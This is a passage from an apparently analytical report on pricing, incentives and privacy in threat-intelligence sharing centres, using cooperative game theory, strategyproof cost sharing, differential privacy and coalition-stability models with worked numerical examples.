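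The remedy is to subtract the cost of sharing from the value of any coalition that would share. A and B are now worth nothing together, since they would not spend 10 to gain 5. A and C are worth 2, and all three are worth 7. Averaging over the six orders in which the members can join gives A 2.67, B 1.67 and C 2.67. B therefore pays 5 − 1.67 = 3.33, and C pays 12 − 2.67 = 9.33. A's reward is 12.67, which covers its cost of 10 and leaves it 2.67.

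The next table repeats the calculation for other costs.

| A's sharing cost | Total net gain from sharing | B's fee | C's fee | A's net gain | A's net gain if it shared under the half rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2.50 | 6.00 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| 4 | 13 | 3.17 | 6.67 | 5.83 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 7 | 3.33 | 9.33 | 2.67 | −1.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 4.67 | 11.67 | 0.33 | −7.50 |

Including the cost also makes the core more useful, because the core no longer allows both firms to free-ride completely. Total fees must now be at least 10, or A would do better to keep the flaw to itself. B will pay at most 5, so C must pay at least 5. B could still pay nothing if C paid 10 or more.

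The drawback of this correction is that each fee depends on every member's benefit. Without C, B would receive no warning, because the two remaining firms could not cover the cost. The server therefore can't set B's fee until it has estimated C's benefit, and an error in that estimate changes what B pays.

The Shapley value and the nucleolus also differ. At a cost of 10, the nucleolus gives each firm 2.33, with fees of 2.67 for B and 9.67 for C. The half formula no longer applies because this isn't a big-boss game. B would add 5 by joining last and C would add 7, a total of 12, but together they add only 7. A veto is not enough for the formula to apply. In *Least cores in energy community games* (2025), one player can likewise block all gains from sharing energy, but the shortcuts for big-boss games apply only in very peculiar cases.

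A centre could instead keep a flat percentage and raise it. If sharing costs A 10, any charge above 59 per cent of the recipients' benefit (10 divided by 17) would induce A to share. At 60 per cent, B would pay 3 and C 7.2, leaving A a gain of 0.2. Flat rates are easy to explain, and each fee again depends only on the payer's own benefit. But some costly items would go unshared at any rate, and a higher rate gives recipients less reason to join. For routine indicators that cost little to pass on, a rate of 50 per cent is probably good enough. Recalculation seems worth the effort for an item like a full account of a breach, which may expose the finder to lawsuits.

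The recalculated reward also gives the finder a reason to exaggerate its sharing cost. If sharing costs A 4 and A reports that cost truthfully, it gains 5.83. If A claims a cost of 10, it receives 12.67 and gains 8.67 after subtracting its real cost of 4. A sharing centre would have to check reported costs or use a standard cost for each type of item.

### When several firms hold the information

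Suppose a fourth firm, D, also finds the flaw that only A knew about, and sharing again costs nothing. Either finder can now tell B and C about it, so a coalition of B, C and D is worth the full 17 without A. Neither finder adds anything to a coalition that already includes the other. The core then contains only one division, in which B and C pay nothing and neither finder gets a reward, because if one finder asked for a reward, the other could offer to share for less.

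The Shapley value still gives A and D 2.83 each, with fees of 1.67 for B and 4 for C. This division is outside the core, because B and C could keep only one of the two finders, A or D, and the three could share the other's 2.83. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009), a tutorial that Vakilinia and Sengupta draw on, warns that the Shapley value is in general unrelated to the core. Brânzei and colleagues give an example in which the entrepreneur expects 10 from one market and 50 from another, and two informants know about each market. By their formula for the core, the entrepreneur keeps all 60.

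A centre could avoid the problem by paying only the first member to report an item, which would also encourage members to report quickly. Duplicate finds may be uncommon for indicators, since Bouwman and colleagues found little overlap between commercial feeds, but the fee model does not prevent duplicates.

Some findings are useful only in combination. Suppose A has a malicious file and D has the logs that show how it got in. C needs both to protect itself, which would be worth 12 to C. *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games* (2022) shows that when a gain requires every member of a group, the Shapley value divides it equally among them. C would therefore keep 4 and pay 8, and A and D would receive 4 each. A centre that charged C the usual half of its benefit would collect only 6.

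Economists have studied markets with a single holder of information since at least *Information market games* (1989), in which only one firm has the technology for a new product. A single holder does not guarantee that stable fees exist. Hou and Driessen (2012), in *The Core and Nucleolus in a Model of Information Transferal*, analysed an innovator who passes a technology to identical firms, and found that the core is empty whenever the game is not superadditive. The fee scheme avoids an empty core because one firm's benefit from a patch doesn't depend on how many others have it. That assumption fails where recipients compete and part of the benefit is an advantage over rivals.

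### Later uses of the Shapley value

Later researchers have kept the Shapley value but changed what it measures. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) applies it to institutions that pool information to detect illicit flows between them. The value of a coalition S is a sum over pairs of institutions,

V(S) = Σ wᵢⱼ × pᵢⱼ(S) × Cᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the volume that passes between institutions i and j, pᵢⱼ(S) is the chance of detecting an illicit flow there, and Cᵢⱼ is the expected cost of missing one. Each institution's share is proportional to the improvement in detection on its own links, weighted by their volume and cost. As in the fee scheme, the total breaks up into pairs, but here no single finder belongs to all of them. Institutions with more cross-border business receive larger shares.

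Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan use the Shapley value to divide the cost of securing firms that depend on one another. In one special case, each pair of linked firms equally splits the savings from not guarding against each other. They prove that, in the general case, no algorithm can compute the shares in a reasonable time for large networks if P differs from NP, as computer scientists conjecture.

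Computing a Shapley value from its definition means examining every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each extra player. The half rule avoids this computation, but the version with sharing costs may not. With 20 affected firms there are about a million groups of recipients, which a computer can handle, but with 50 there are about a quadrillion. *SI-ChainFL* (2026), a scheme that rewards participants in high-speed rail for helping to train a shared machine-learning model, therefore uses an approximation. A sharing centre could average each firm's contribution over a few thousand randomly chosen orders of joining.

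Deciding who contributed what is a harder problem. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) set out four rules for paying software developers who improve security, each matching one of the properties that define the Shapley value. A developer who contributes nothing gets nothing, one whose fix helps several projects is paid for each, a person's role in the team makes no difference, and the team shares out the whole reward. In their experiment, however, they paid every member of a team the same, because several developers may work on a fix that only one submits, and individual bonuses might have set team-mates against one another.

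Their experiment involved 84 students in 14 teams. Eight teams could earn bonus marks for reducing the security problems that automated scanners found in their code, and the other six for improving overall code quality. The first group ended with significantly fewer security problems per line of code. Collective rewards can therefore work, at least when software can measure the result. But equal rewards break the first of the four rules, since a student who did nothing for security received the same bonus as the rest. A sharing centre that rewarded a whole industry group for its findings would encourage the same free-riding.

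Rass and colleagues also cite *Who is the Real Hero?* (2023), in which Sun and colleagues combine several kinds of data to measure each developer's contribution to a shared software project. A sharing centre could borrow the general approach but not the measurements, which are specific to software development. In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed a modified Shapley value for threat intelligence.

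### Testing the fees in a simulation

Vakilinia and Sengupta compared their scheme with a flat-rate one in a simulation of ten organisations and 100 vulnerabilities. A randomly chosen organisation found each vulnerability, and each of the others had a 50 per cent chance of being exposed to it. Benefits rose with size, from an average of 10 per warning for the smallest organisation to 100 for the largest. The flat-rate scheme charged 20 per warning and paid the finder 100. Vakilinia and Sengupta report that their scheme spread the gains more evenly and paid higher rewards.

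Both results follow from the settings. On average, each organisation finds 10 of the flaws and is exposed to 45 of the other 90. If only exposed organisations pay the flat fee, the expected results over the whole cycle are as follows.

| | Smallest organisation | Largest organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from warnings | 450 | 4,500 |
| Net gain with flat rates | 550 | 4,600 |
| Net gain with the half rule | 1,575 | 3,375 |

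The half rule narrows the gap considerably. Under flat rates, the smallest organisation pays 20 for warnings worth about 10 to it and comes out ahead only because of the rewards for its own findings.

The half rule's rewards are higher, however, because the flat fee was set at 20. An average of 4.5 organisations are exposed to each flaw, so a flat fee of 27.50 would have paid for the same average reward as the half rule, 123.75. The fee of 20 raises an average of only 90 per flaw, which doesn't even cover the flat reward of 100.

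The simulation cannot show whether either scheme reduces free-riding. Its organisations share every flaw they find, buy every warning that applies to them and never leave, so the total benefit is about 24,750 under both schemes. In practice, the smallest organisation would have good reason to refuse warnings at the flat rate. The simulated server also knows each organisation's true benefit. If organisations had to report their own benefit, the largest, which pays about 2,250 in fees under the half rule, could save 1,125 by reporting half the real figure, with no change to its rewards.

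## Learning members' true benefits without exposing them

A firm that understates its benefit pays a lower fee, but it may also cut the reward so far that the finder withholds the item. In the earlier example, a warning from A is worth 5 to B and 12 to C, and the half rule charges them 2.5 and 6. Suppose sharing the warning costs A 3. If C reports a benefit of 2, its fee falls to 1. A's reward is then 3.5, which still covers its cost, so A shares the warning and C saves 5.

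B is tempted to do the same. If B also understates its benefit and reports 3, the reward falls to 2.5, A withholds the warning and everyone loses. Each recipient therefore wants to report as little as possible and have the other pay enough to keep A willing to share. Uncertainty about A's cost makes understating riskier but doesn't remove the incentive. If C thinks the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8.5, and expects B to be honest, its best report is 9.5. This lowers C's fee from 6 to 4.75 but creates a 15 per cent chance that the reward will be too low for A to share the warning. C's expected gain still rises from 6 to 6.2.

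Fees that take the sharing cost into account have the same weakness. At a sharing cost of 11, the Shapley fees are 3.33 for B and 9.83 for C. If C reports a benefit of 6.5 instead of 12, its fee falls to 6.33 and B's rises to 4.83, so B, which reported honestly, pays part of C's share.

### Equal shares for those who accept

Economists call a charging rule truthful, or strategyproof, if no firm can gain by misreporting its benefit, whatever the other firms report. Under such a rule, a firm's report can affect whether it buys but not the price it pays.

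*Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) analysed rules of this kind for users who share the cost of a network. In the simplest rule, the centre offers the item to every firm at an equal share of the cost. It drops any firm whose reported benefit is below that share, divides the cost among the rest and repeats this until every remaining firm accepts.

Suppose sharing costs A 11. The centre asks B and C for 5.5 each. B drops out because the warning is worth only 5 to it. C then agrees to pay the full 11, because the warning is worth 12 to it. C gains 1 and B gets nothing, although B would gain 5 from the warning and sending it to B would cost nothing extra.

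Neither firm can gain by lying. If C reported 10, it would miss a warning that it could have had for 11. If B reported 6, it would pay 5.5 for something worth 5. The rule works because a firm's share never falls when others drop out, so a firm that refuses 5.5 would not be offered a lower price later.

This property depends on Moulin and Shenker's assumption that the cost is submodular, meaning that the cost of adding a recipient never rises as the group grows. Analysts' time fits the assumption, because A does most of the work once. The risk of a leak probably fits too, since a second leak of the same item does little further damage.

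The centre can also charge unequal shares. If it charged B a quarter of the cost and C three-quarters, they would pay 2.75 and 8.25, and both would accept. The centre would have to base these proportions on something the firms can't easily misreport, such as their number of employees. Moulin and Shenker prove that the rule using the Shapley value (here, equal shares) has the smallest worst-case loss of all rules of this type. With two firms and a cost of 11, equal shares can lose at most 5.5 of net benefit, while the one-to-three division can lose up to 8.25. A centre that knows larger firms usually benefit more would probably still do better with shares based on size.

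Equal shares give recipients no reason to lie, but the finder can still gain by exaggerating its cost. If A's actual cost of sharing is 3, its best strategy is to claim almost 12. B would then drop out, and C would pay the full amount claimed. An honest finder only breaks even, so the centre would have to add a margin to the verified cost to give A a reason to share.

### Pivotal fees

Pivotal fees, also known as Vickrey-Clarke-Groves fees, serve both firms. The centre shares the item if the reported benefits add up to more than the cost. Each recipient then pays only the part of the cost that the others' reported benefits leave uncovered:

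fee of firm i = max(0, cost − total benefit reported by the other firms).

C's reported benefit of 12 covers the whole cost without B, so B pays nothing. B's benefit of 5 falls 6 short of the cost, so C pays 6. C's report doesn't change this amount, but if C reported less than 6, A would not share the warning and C would lose its gain of 6.

However, the fees bring in only 6 of the 11 that A needs. The shortfall is even larger for more valuable warnings. If the warning were worth 12 to each firm, neither would pay anything and the centre would have to cover the full 11. In a large sharing centre, one firm's benefit will rarely decide whether an item is worth sharing, so most fees would be zero.

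Moulin and Shenker distinguish this rule from the traditional pivotal mechanism, which never runs a deficit but can charge a firm more than its benefit. In this example, the traditional mechanism would charge each firm 5.5 and charge C another 0.5 because its report changes the decision. The fees would exceed the cost by 0.5, but B would lose 0.5 by taking part. The table compares the rules when both firms report honestly and sharing costs 11.

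| | B pays | C pays | Collected | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule | – | – | A doesn't share | 0 |
| Equal shares | gets no warning | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Pivotal fees | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Traditional pivotal mechanism | 5.5 | 6 | 11.5 | 6 |

Firms can also easily manipulate pivotal fees together. B already pays nothing for the warning, so it can raise its report from 5 to 11 at no cost to itself. C's fee then falls from 6 to 0, and the centre has to pay A the whole 11. B can do this favour without an agreement with C, and firms that deal with each other repeatedly would have reason to return it.

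Equal shares resist this kind of collusion, because no group of firms can misreport so that one gains and none loses. But that guarantee doesn't cover private payments between members. C could offer B a payment of 1 to report a benefit of 6. Both would then pay the centre 5.5. After the private payment, B's net gain would be 0.5 and C's would be 5.5. The lie would improve the result, because B would now receive the warning.

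### Why the shortfall is unavoidable

Moulin and Shenker cite a 1976 theorem by Green, Kohlberg and Laffont that no rule can always be truthful, efficient and exactly balanced. Truthful means that reporting its benefit honestly is each firm's best choice, whatever the others report. Efficient means that the firms share an item whenever its total benefit exceeds the cost, and that the item reaches every firm whose benefit exceeds the extra cost of serving that firm. Balanced means that the fees equal the cost. The theorem applies to rules that must work for any benefits the firms might have, and it assumes that paying one dollar more always makes a firm exactly one dollar worse off.

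The example shows why this is so if firms can refuse to pay more than their benefit. When C's benefit is 12, an efficient rule gives B the warning however small B's benefit is. A truthful rule must charge B the same fee whatever benefit it reports, because otherwise B would report the benefit with the lowest fee. B must be willing to pay that fee even when its benefit is almost zero, so the fee can't be above zero. Similarly, when B's benefit is 5, C receives the warning whenever its own benefit is above 6, so C's fee can't be more than 6. Any efficient, truthful and voluntary rule therefore collects at most 6 of the 11.

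*Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (2017) notes that the impossibility also applies to rules that may collect more than the cost. A centre can escape it with outside money, such as a government grant to cover the shortfall from pivotal fees. Without outside money, it has to accept some exclusion or dishonesty. Moulin and Shenker (2001), in *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, the published version of the earlier paper, compare the deficit from pivotal fees with the loss from equal shares. For a fixed cost, their formulas put the largest deficit at the whole cost, however many firms there are, and the largest loss at half the cost with two firms and 1.93 times the cost with ten.

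Allowing the centre to exclude firms reduces the remaining loss. *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2023) evaluates rules by their social cost, which is the cost of the item plus the benefits lost by firms that go without it. With ten firms, the social cost under equal shares is never more than 2.9 times the minimum. If the centre had to serve either everyone or no one, the social cost under any truthful rule that covered its costs could reach at least 9.1 times the minimum.

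Mazorra is mainly concerned with firms that register under several names. Under pivotal fees, C could register twice and report 11 under each name, and nobody would pay anything. Under equal shares, C could also gain from a second name. The centre would divide the cost by three and ask for 3.67 per name. B would accept, so C would pay 7.33 for its two names instead of 11. Both firms would be better off, and the total net gain would rise from 1 to 6. Mazorra proves that the limit of 2.9 still holds when firms use false names under equal shares. Rules that remove the incentive to use false names do worse, with a limit of at least 5.5 for ten firms under fairly general conditions. A sharing centre that checks its members' identities avoids most of the problem, though a corporate group might still register its subsidiaries separately.

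### Delay instead of exclusion

A centre can also make non-payers wait. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (Guo, Yang and Babar, 2020) considers a non-profit programme that buys a vulnerability and passes the information to everyone. Firms that pay receive it at once, and the others receive it free after a delay. The information's value to each firm falls steadily to zero over its useful life.

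The delay has to be long enough to make paying worthwhile. In the earlier example, C would pay 11 for early access only if B had to wait for at least eleven-twelfths of the warning's useful life. By then the warning would still be worth something to B, but only 0.42.

Choosing the shortest workable delay from the firms' own reports brings back the incentive to lie. In one of the paper's examples, an item of information costs 1 and is worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.26 and 0.26 to four firms. With honest reports, the first two firms pay 0.5 each and the others wait for 62.5 per cent of the item's life. If the firm with a benefit of 0.8 reports 0.26, the shortest workable delay rises to about 96 per cent. All four firms would then rather pay 0.25 each than wait, so the dishonest firm halves its fee.

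Guo and colleagues solve this by randomly splitting the firms into two groups and using each group's reports to set the other group's delay, so a firm's report doesn't affect its own delay. The rule is truthful and balanced, and under two further assumptions the longest wait is on average at most four times what it would be under the manipulable rule. For ten firms with benefits spread evenly between zero and the full cost, the researchers calculated that waiting times would add up to an average of 3.01 item lifetimes under this rule but only 1.13 under ordinary equal shares, even though equal shares never release the item to non-payers during its useful life. Delaying release also suits vulnerabilities better than short-lived indicators.

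### A server that calculates benefits itself

In Vakilinia and Sengupta's scheme, the server calculates how much each firm benefits from a warning based on the systems the firm has registered, so firms don't have to report the benefit themselves. A firm would have some reason to be honest about its software, because it would get no warnings about products it left off the list.

The server needs much more than that. To distinguish the hospital from the manufacturer in the earlier example, it would need information on which version each one runs, whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, what data the system holds, what a breach would cost, how quickly each firm installs fixes and which warnings it gets elsewhere. An outside scan could check some of this, but the server would have to rely on the firm's own report of its likely loss. A hospital that described its patient database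 as a test system would pay a lower fee and still receive the warning.

A centre could instead charge standard rates based on, for example, industry, size and product. Firms could then do little to lower their fees except give up the warnings. Standard rates would be wrong for many members, but the centre's individual estimates might be wrong too, as the hospital's wide range showed.

A detailed register of members' systems would also be very useful to an attacker, so a centre that collected one would have to protect it at least as well as the threat intelligence.

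### What a fee reveals

Even if the register stays secret, fees can reveal part of what it contains. Vakilinia and Sengupta give the example of a firm willing to pay a large sum for news of a flaw in a particular database product. An attacker who learned this could conclude that the firm uses the product to store valuable information. Under the half rule, anyone who sees that C paid 6 can double that to get C's exact benefit.

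The attacker can work out C's fee without seeing it. A knows that its reward was 8.5, so if B discloses that it paid 2.5, A can infer that C paid 6. Vakilinia and Sengupta therefore assume an adversary who knows the reward, has other information about the members and may be working with some of them.

The truthful rules differ in how much they reveal about members' benefits. A firm that pays an equal share of 5.5 reveals only that its benefit is at least 5.5. Pivotal fees can expose other members' exact benefits. If C knows that sharing cost 11 and that B is the only other recipient, it can subtract its own fee of 6 and learn that B's benefit is exactly 5.

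### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one participant from a published result, by adding randomness to the result. Researchers developed it for statistical databases. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two groups D and D′ that differ in one member, and for any set of results O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with a particular member as without it. The limit rises to 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 7.4 times at ε = 2. The definition also means that any result that is possible with the member must be possible without it, because a positive left-hand side can't satisfy the inequality if the right-hand side is zero.

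The Laplace mechanism, a common technique, adds random noise in proportion to the most that one member could change the result. Vakilinia and Sengupta reject it because benefits vary so widely that the noise could push a firm's fee above its benefit. They instead use the exponential mechanism, which scores every possible result and draws one at random, favouring high scores. The probability of a result is proportional to exp(ε × score / 2Δ), where Δ is the most that one member can change any score.

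### The two algorithms

The 2019 scheme starts from the fees and reward under the half rule, which it treats as fair. It also sets a permitted deviation, δ, from each fair amount. One algorithm then chooses the finder's reward:

1. Calculate the fair reward, which is half of the recipients' total benefit.
2. List the possible rewards that are less than δ away from it.
3. Give each one a score of 1 / (d + 1), where d is its distance from the fair amount. The fair reward itself scores 1.
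4. Draw a reward at random with the exponential mechanism's probabilities.

The other algorithm divides the chosen reward among the recipients:

1. List every combination of fees that adds up to the reward and keeps each fee within δ of its fair level.
2. Score each combination in the same way, using the sum of its deviations as d.
3. Draw one combination at random.

Suppose B's fair fee is 2.5, C's is 6 and δ is 2. The reward can be between 6.5 and 10.5. If the draw gives 9.5, the fees might be 3 and 6.5, which deviate from the fair fees by a total of 1, or 1.5 and 8, which deviate by a total of 3. At ε = 1, the first pair is only about 15 per cent more likely than the second.

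The score has practical weaknesses. It halves at a distance of 1 and then flattens out, so large deviations are almost as likely as moderate ones. It also depends on the unit of currency, because a deviation of $1,000 counts as 1 if the centre works in thousands of dollars and as 1,000 if it works in dollars. Listing every combination of fees also soon becomes impractical, since ten recipients with 20 possible fees each could produce up to about 500 billion combinations.

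Vakilinia and Sengupta tested the algorithms in a simulation. They measured privacy leakage by comparing the distribution of results with and without one organisation, and unfairness by the average distance from the fair amounts. Raising ε made the results fairer but increased leakage, though at a diminishing rate. Widening the permitted deviation reduced leakage but increased unfairness proportionally. Leakage and unfairness both fell as the number of organisations rose from 10 to 30.

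### Where the privacy guarantee fails

The algorithm that sets the reward is not differentially private, because its range of possible rewards depends on the members' true benefits. In one of the paper's illustrations, the fair reward is 50 and δ is 10, so the reward lies between 40 and 60. Suppose one recipient's fair fee is 5. Without that firm, the fair reward would be 45 and the range 35 to 55. A reward of 58 is then possible only if the firm is among the recipients, so an attacker who sees that reward and knows δ and the other firms' benefits can be certain that the firm runs the flawed software.

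At ε = 1, the reward falls between 55 and 60 nearly a quarter of the time. A firm with a fair fee of 20 or more would be exposed every time, because the two ranges would not overlap.

Vakilinia and Sengupta recognise that every reward must remain possible when a member leaves, and they require δ to be large enough to ensure this. No value of δ can do so while the range is centred on the true amount, because removing a paying member always moves both ends of the range. They adapt their proof from a standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014). The usual argument works when the list of possible results is the same whoever takes part. The 2019 proof uses one list for the groups with and without the departing member, but the algorithm gives each group a different list. The algorithm that sets the fees has the same flaw.

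Vakilinia and Sengupta measure leakage with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which should have revealed the problem because it is infinite if a result is possible with a member but impossible without it. They report leakage of no more than about 0.1, so the simulation presumably left out such results or held the range fixed.

The permitted deviation can also make fees unacceptable. In the illustration, δ must exceed 7 to meet the paper's requirement. Even with a δ of 7, a firm with a benefit of 5 and a fair fee of 2.5 could pay up to 9.5 and lose 4.5 on the warning. Vakilinia and Sengupta rejected Laplace noise to avoid this outcome. For no fee to exceed the payer's benefit, δ could be at most half the smallest benefit, or 2.5 in this case.

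Privacy and acceptable fees inevitably conflict to some extent if an attacker can see the fees. A firm that doesn't run the flawed software gets no benefit from the warning, so it should never pay. Differential privacy would then require the firm to pay nothing even if it did run the software, because any positive fee would reveal that it did. A centre with visible fees could therefore provide differential privacy only by charging nobody or by sometimes charging firms for warnings they don't need.

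### Repairing the scheme

The centre could restore the guarantee by fixing the range of possible rewards, for example at 0 to 100, whoever the recipients are. With the paper's score, though, the draw would be almost useless. If the fair reward is 50 and ε is 1, the result would be within 10 of it only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if the centre ignored the members' benefits.

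A score that falls steadily as the reward moves away from the fair amount works better. If no member's fair fee can exceed 5, the centre can make the probability of a reward proportional to exp(−ε × d / 10), where d is the reward's distance from the fair amount. At ε = 1, the reward is within 10 of the fair amount 64 per cent of the time. Rewards may still vary too much. A finder with a sharing cost of 45 would gain 5 from a fair reward of 50, but would refuse about 30 per cent of the offers because they would be below 45.

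The noise also has to grow with the largest fee. C pays 6 of the 8.5 in the original example, so hiding its presence at ε = 1 would require random changes larger than the reward. Repeated warnings weaken the protection further because the values of ε can add up. A firm that received 45 warnings a year at ε = 1 would have a combined ε of 45, which provides no useful protection.

If the centre sends each member its exact bill in private, only the reward, which the finder sees, needs random noise. Fees and rewards would no longer match for each item, so the centre would need a reserve to cover the difference. It would also have to trust members to keep their own bills secret, though a member that disclosed its bill would mainly expose itself.

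Secure multi-party computation removes the need for a server that knows everything, because firms can jointly calculate a result from encrypted or divided data without showing one another their figures. *A Model for Secure and Mutually Beneficial Software Vulnerability Sharing* (Davidson, Fenn and Cid, 2016) proposed an approach of this kind for two competitors. In *Vulnerability market as a public-good auction with privacy preservation* (Vakilinia and Sengupta, 2020), organisations bid jointly for a vulnerability, and cryptography hides their bids. *Cryptobazaar* (Novakovic, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sealed-bid auction that keeps losing bids secret, lets anyone verify the outcome and needs only one auctioneer, whom the bidders don't have to trust. Bidders can still lie in a hidden bid, so a centre would also need a rule that gives them no reason to, such as equal shares.

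Secure computation also does not limit what the result itself reveals. SCRAM, a system developed at MIT, uses it to combine companies' data on cyber losses. *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*, from MIT News, describes how companies contribute encrypted data and then use their own keys to decrypt only the result. Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, nevertheless showed that the combined results could disclose sensitive information about individual companies. It also found existing privacy methods inadequate for groups as small as SCRAM's and proposed two alternatives. One breaks each number into yes-or-no questions and randomises the answers, and the other groups similar values and reports only summaries. The same problem arises when a warning affects only a handful of firms.

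*Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy* (2019) showed that careless implementations of the exponential mechanism can destroy its privacy even when the design is sound, partly because computers round numbers. The paper also gives an exact method that needs limited extra computation. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) describe common hazards of this sort for organisations that buy or build such systems.

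A small sharing centre would probably do better to publish a fixed reward for each type of item, based on past averages, and to bill members privately at standard rates. The reward would then reveal nothing about who needed a particular warning. Some finders with unusually high costs would withhold their information, and the centre would need a reserve for years when rewards exceeded fees.

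## Predicting who joins when outsiders also benefit

The fee schemes described so far assume that an organisation gets nothing from shared intelligence unless it joins and pays. When intelligence leaks to outsiders, that assumption fails and they would pay less to join. Economists study such cases with models of endogenous coalition formation, in which each organisation chooses whether to join. When most of the benefit leaks out, these models predict that coalitions will be small and able to charge only a small fee.

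### Internal and external stability

The standard test comes from a 1983 paper on price cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues. A cartel cuts its output to raise prices, but a firm outside it gets the same high price and can sell as much as it likes. A member may therefore do better by leaving. Let M(s) be what a member gains in a coalition of s organisations, and O(s) what an outsider gains when s others are members. The coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving,

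M(s) ≥ O(s − 1),

and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining,

O(s) ≥ M(s + 1).

A stable coalition passes both tests.

Economists have applied the test mostly to climate treaties, because every country benefits from other countries' emission cuts. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) found that typically only two or three countries would join a treaty without extra incentives. A 2006 paper found that at most four would join, however many countries there are, if benefits and costs are quadratic.

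*Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) shows where such small numbers come from. In its model, a treaty's members choose the emission cuts that are best for them jointly. A country with population P, whose fellow members have a combined population R, stays in the treaty if

(R + P)² ≥ 2R² + P²,

which simplifies to 2P ≥ R. A country therefore leaves once the other members together are more than twice its size. If all countries are the same size, at most three can be members. Small countries are the keenest to leave, because joining would force them to cut emissions sharply while the other members would do only a little more in return.

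### Why coalition values leave leakage out

In the fee scheme's coalitional game, a firm on its own always has a value of zero. When benefits leak to outsiders, no single number can describe what that firm gets, because it depends on whether the others keep sharing. The firm may get most of the benefit without joining if they do, but it gets nothing if they stop.

Some climate economists continue to use the coalitional game by assuming that the remaining members split up whenever anyone leaves. Under that assumption, a treaty that includes every country can be stable, because a country that leaves loses all the benefits of cooperation. The fee scheme's core relies on a similar assumption, which is implausible for a sharing centre. If one of fifty banks left, the other forty-nine would still benefit from warning one another.

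Grabisch and colleagues point out that the usual rules for dividing the benefit, including the core, the Shapley value and the nucleolus, also assume that everyone joins. They generalise the Shapley value by averaging what each player adds across the possible sequences of joining and leaving, so it also works when only some players end up in the coalition.

### An illustration with ten organisations

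As an invented example, suppose ten identical organisations could each contribute threat intelligence at a cost of 10. If s of them contribute, each contributor's security benefit is 100(1 − 0.5^s), so each additional contributor halves the remaining danger. Suppose also that leakage is complete, so outsiders get the same benefit without contributing.

| Contributors | Benefit to each organisation | Contributor's net gain | What it would gain by leaving | Total net gain of all ten |
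|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 0 | 490 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 730 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 845 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 83.8 | 87.5 | 898 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 86.9 | 93.8 | 919 |
| 6 | 98.4 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 924 |
| 7 | 99.2 | 89.2 | 98.4 | 922 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 89.9 | 99.8 | 899 |

The stable coalition has three members, because the third contributor gains 12.5 from joining at a cost of 10, while a fourth would gain only 6.25. The total net gain is highest with six contributors. The sixth adds about 1.6 to each of the ten organisations, or 16 in total, which exceeds its cost of 10, while a seventh would add only about 8 in total. Having all ten contribute produces a higher total net gain than having three, but a lower one than having six.

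The test does not predict which three organisations join. Each of the seven outsiders gains 87.5 and each member only 77.5, so every organisation would prefer that three others join. In a sector of a hundred organisations, the best number of contributors would rise to nine, but still only three would join.

### The highest fee a member will pay

With partial leakage, outsiders receive a fraction λ of the members' benefit. The highest fee a contributing member will pay is its benefit inside, minus its contribution cost, minus the benefit it would still receive after leaving:

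highest fee = 100(1 − 0.5^s) − 10 − λ × 100(1 − 0.5^(s−1)).

With ten members and 50 per cent leakage, a member's benefit is 99.9 inside the coalition and 49.9 after leaving, so the highest fee is 99.9 − 10 − 49.9 = 40. The next table gives the highest fee for other cases.

| Leakage | 3 members | 6 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.5 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| 50% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 80% | 17.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
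| 90% | 10.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 2.5 | −8.4 | −9.9 |

A ten-member centre can charge almost nothing at 90 per cent leakage, and at 100 per cent it would have to pay its members to stay. When leakage is below 50 per cent, members are willing to pay more as the centre grows. Above 50 per cent, they are willing to pay less, because growth improves outsiders' free protection more than members' own.

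Small changes in the fee can have large effects. At 80 per cent leakage, a fee of 10 keeps all ten members. If the fee is 12, a fifth member would not pay it, so the stable coalition has only four members and the centre's income falls from 100 to 48.

These limits apply to a member's fee minus any rewards. If ten identical members pay one another for intelligence, their fees and rewards cancel out, and leakage limits only what the centre can collect for its running costs. The limits matter more for members that receive intelligence but find little. When such a member leaves, the number of contributors stays the same, so it will pay at most (1 − λ) times its benefit. Under the half rule, these members are better off outside once leakage exceeds 50 per cent.

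In the earlier example, A's warning was worth 5 to B and 12 to C, with fees of 2.5 and 6. At 60 per cent leakage, B would get 3 without paying if C paid and patched, which is more than the 2.5 it would keep as a paying member. But a firm cannot count on leakage if the finder would not share without its fee. If sharing costs A 3, B's fee alone would not cover that cost, so A would withhold the warning unless C paid. C therefore pays while B free-rides.

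How much outsiders benefit probably depends more on the type of intelligence than on which centre shares it. When a member reports a software flaw and the maker publishes a fix, outsiders benefit almost as much as members. A detection rule that each member installs on its own network protects outsiders much less. A centre might therefore charge for detection rules and early access, and seek other funding for its work on software flaws.

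### How others react to an exit

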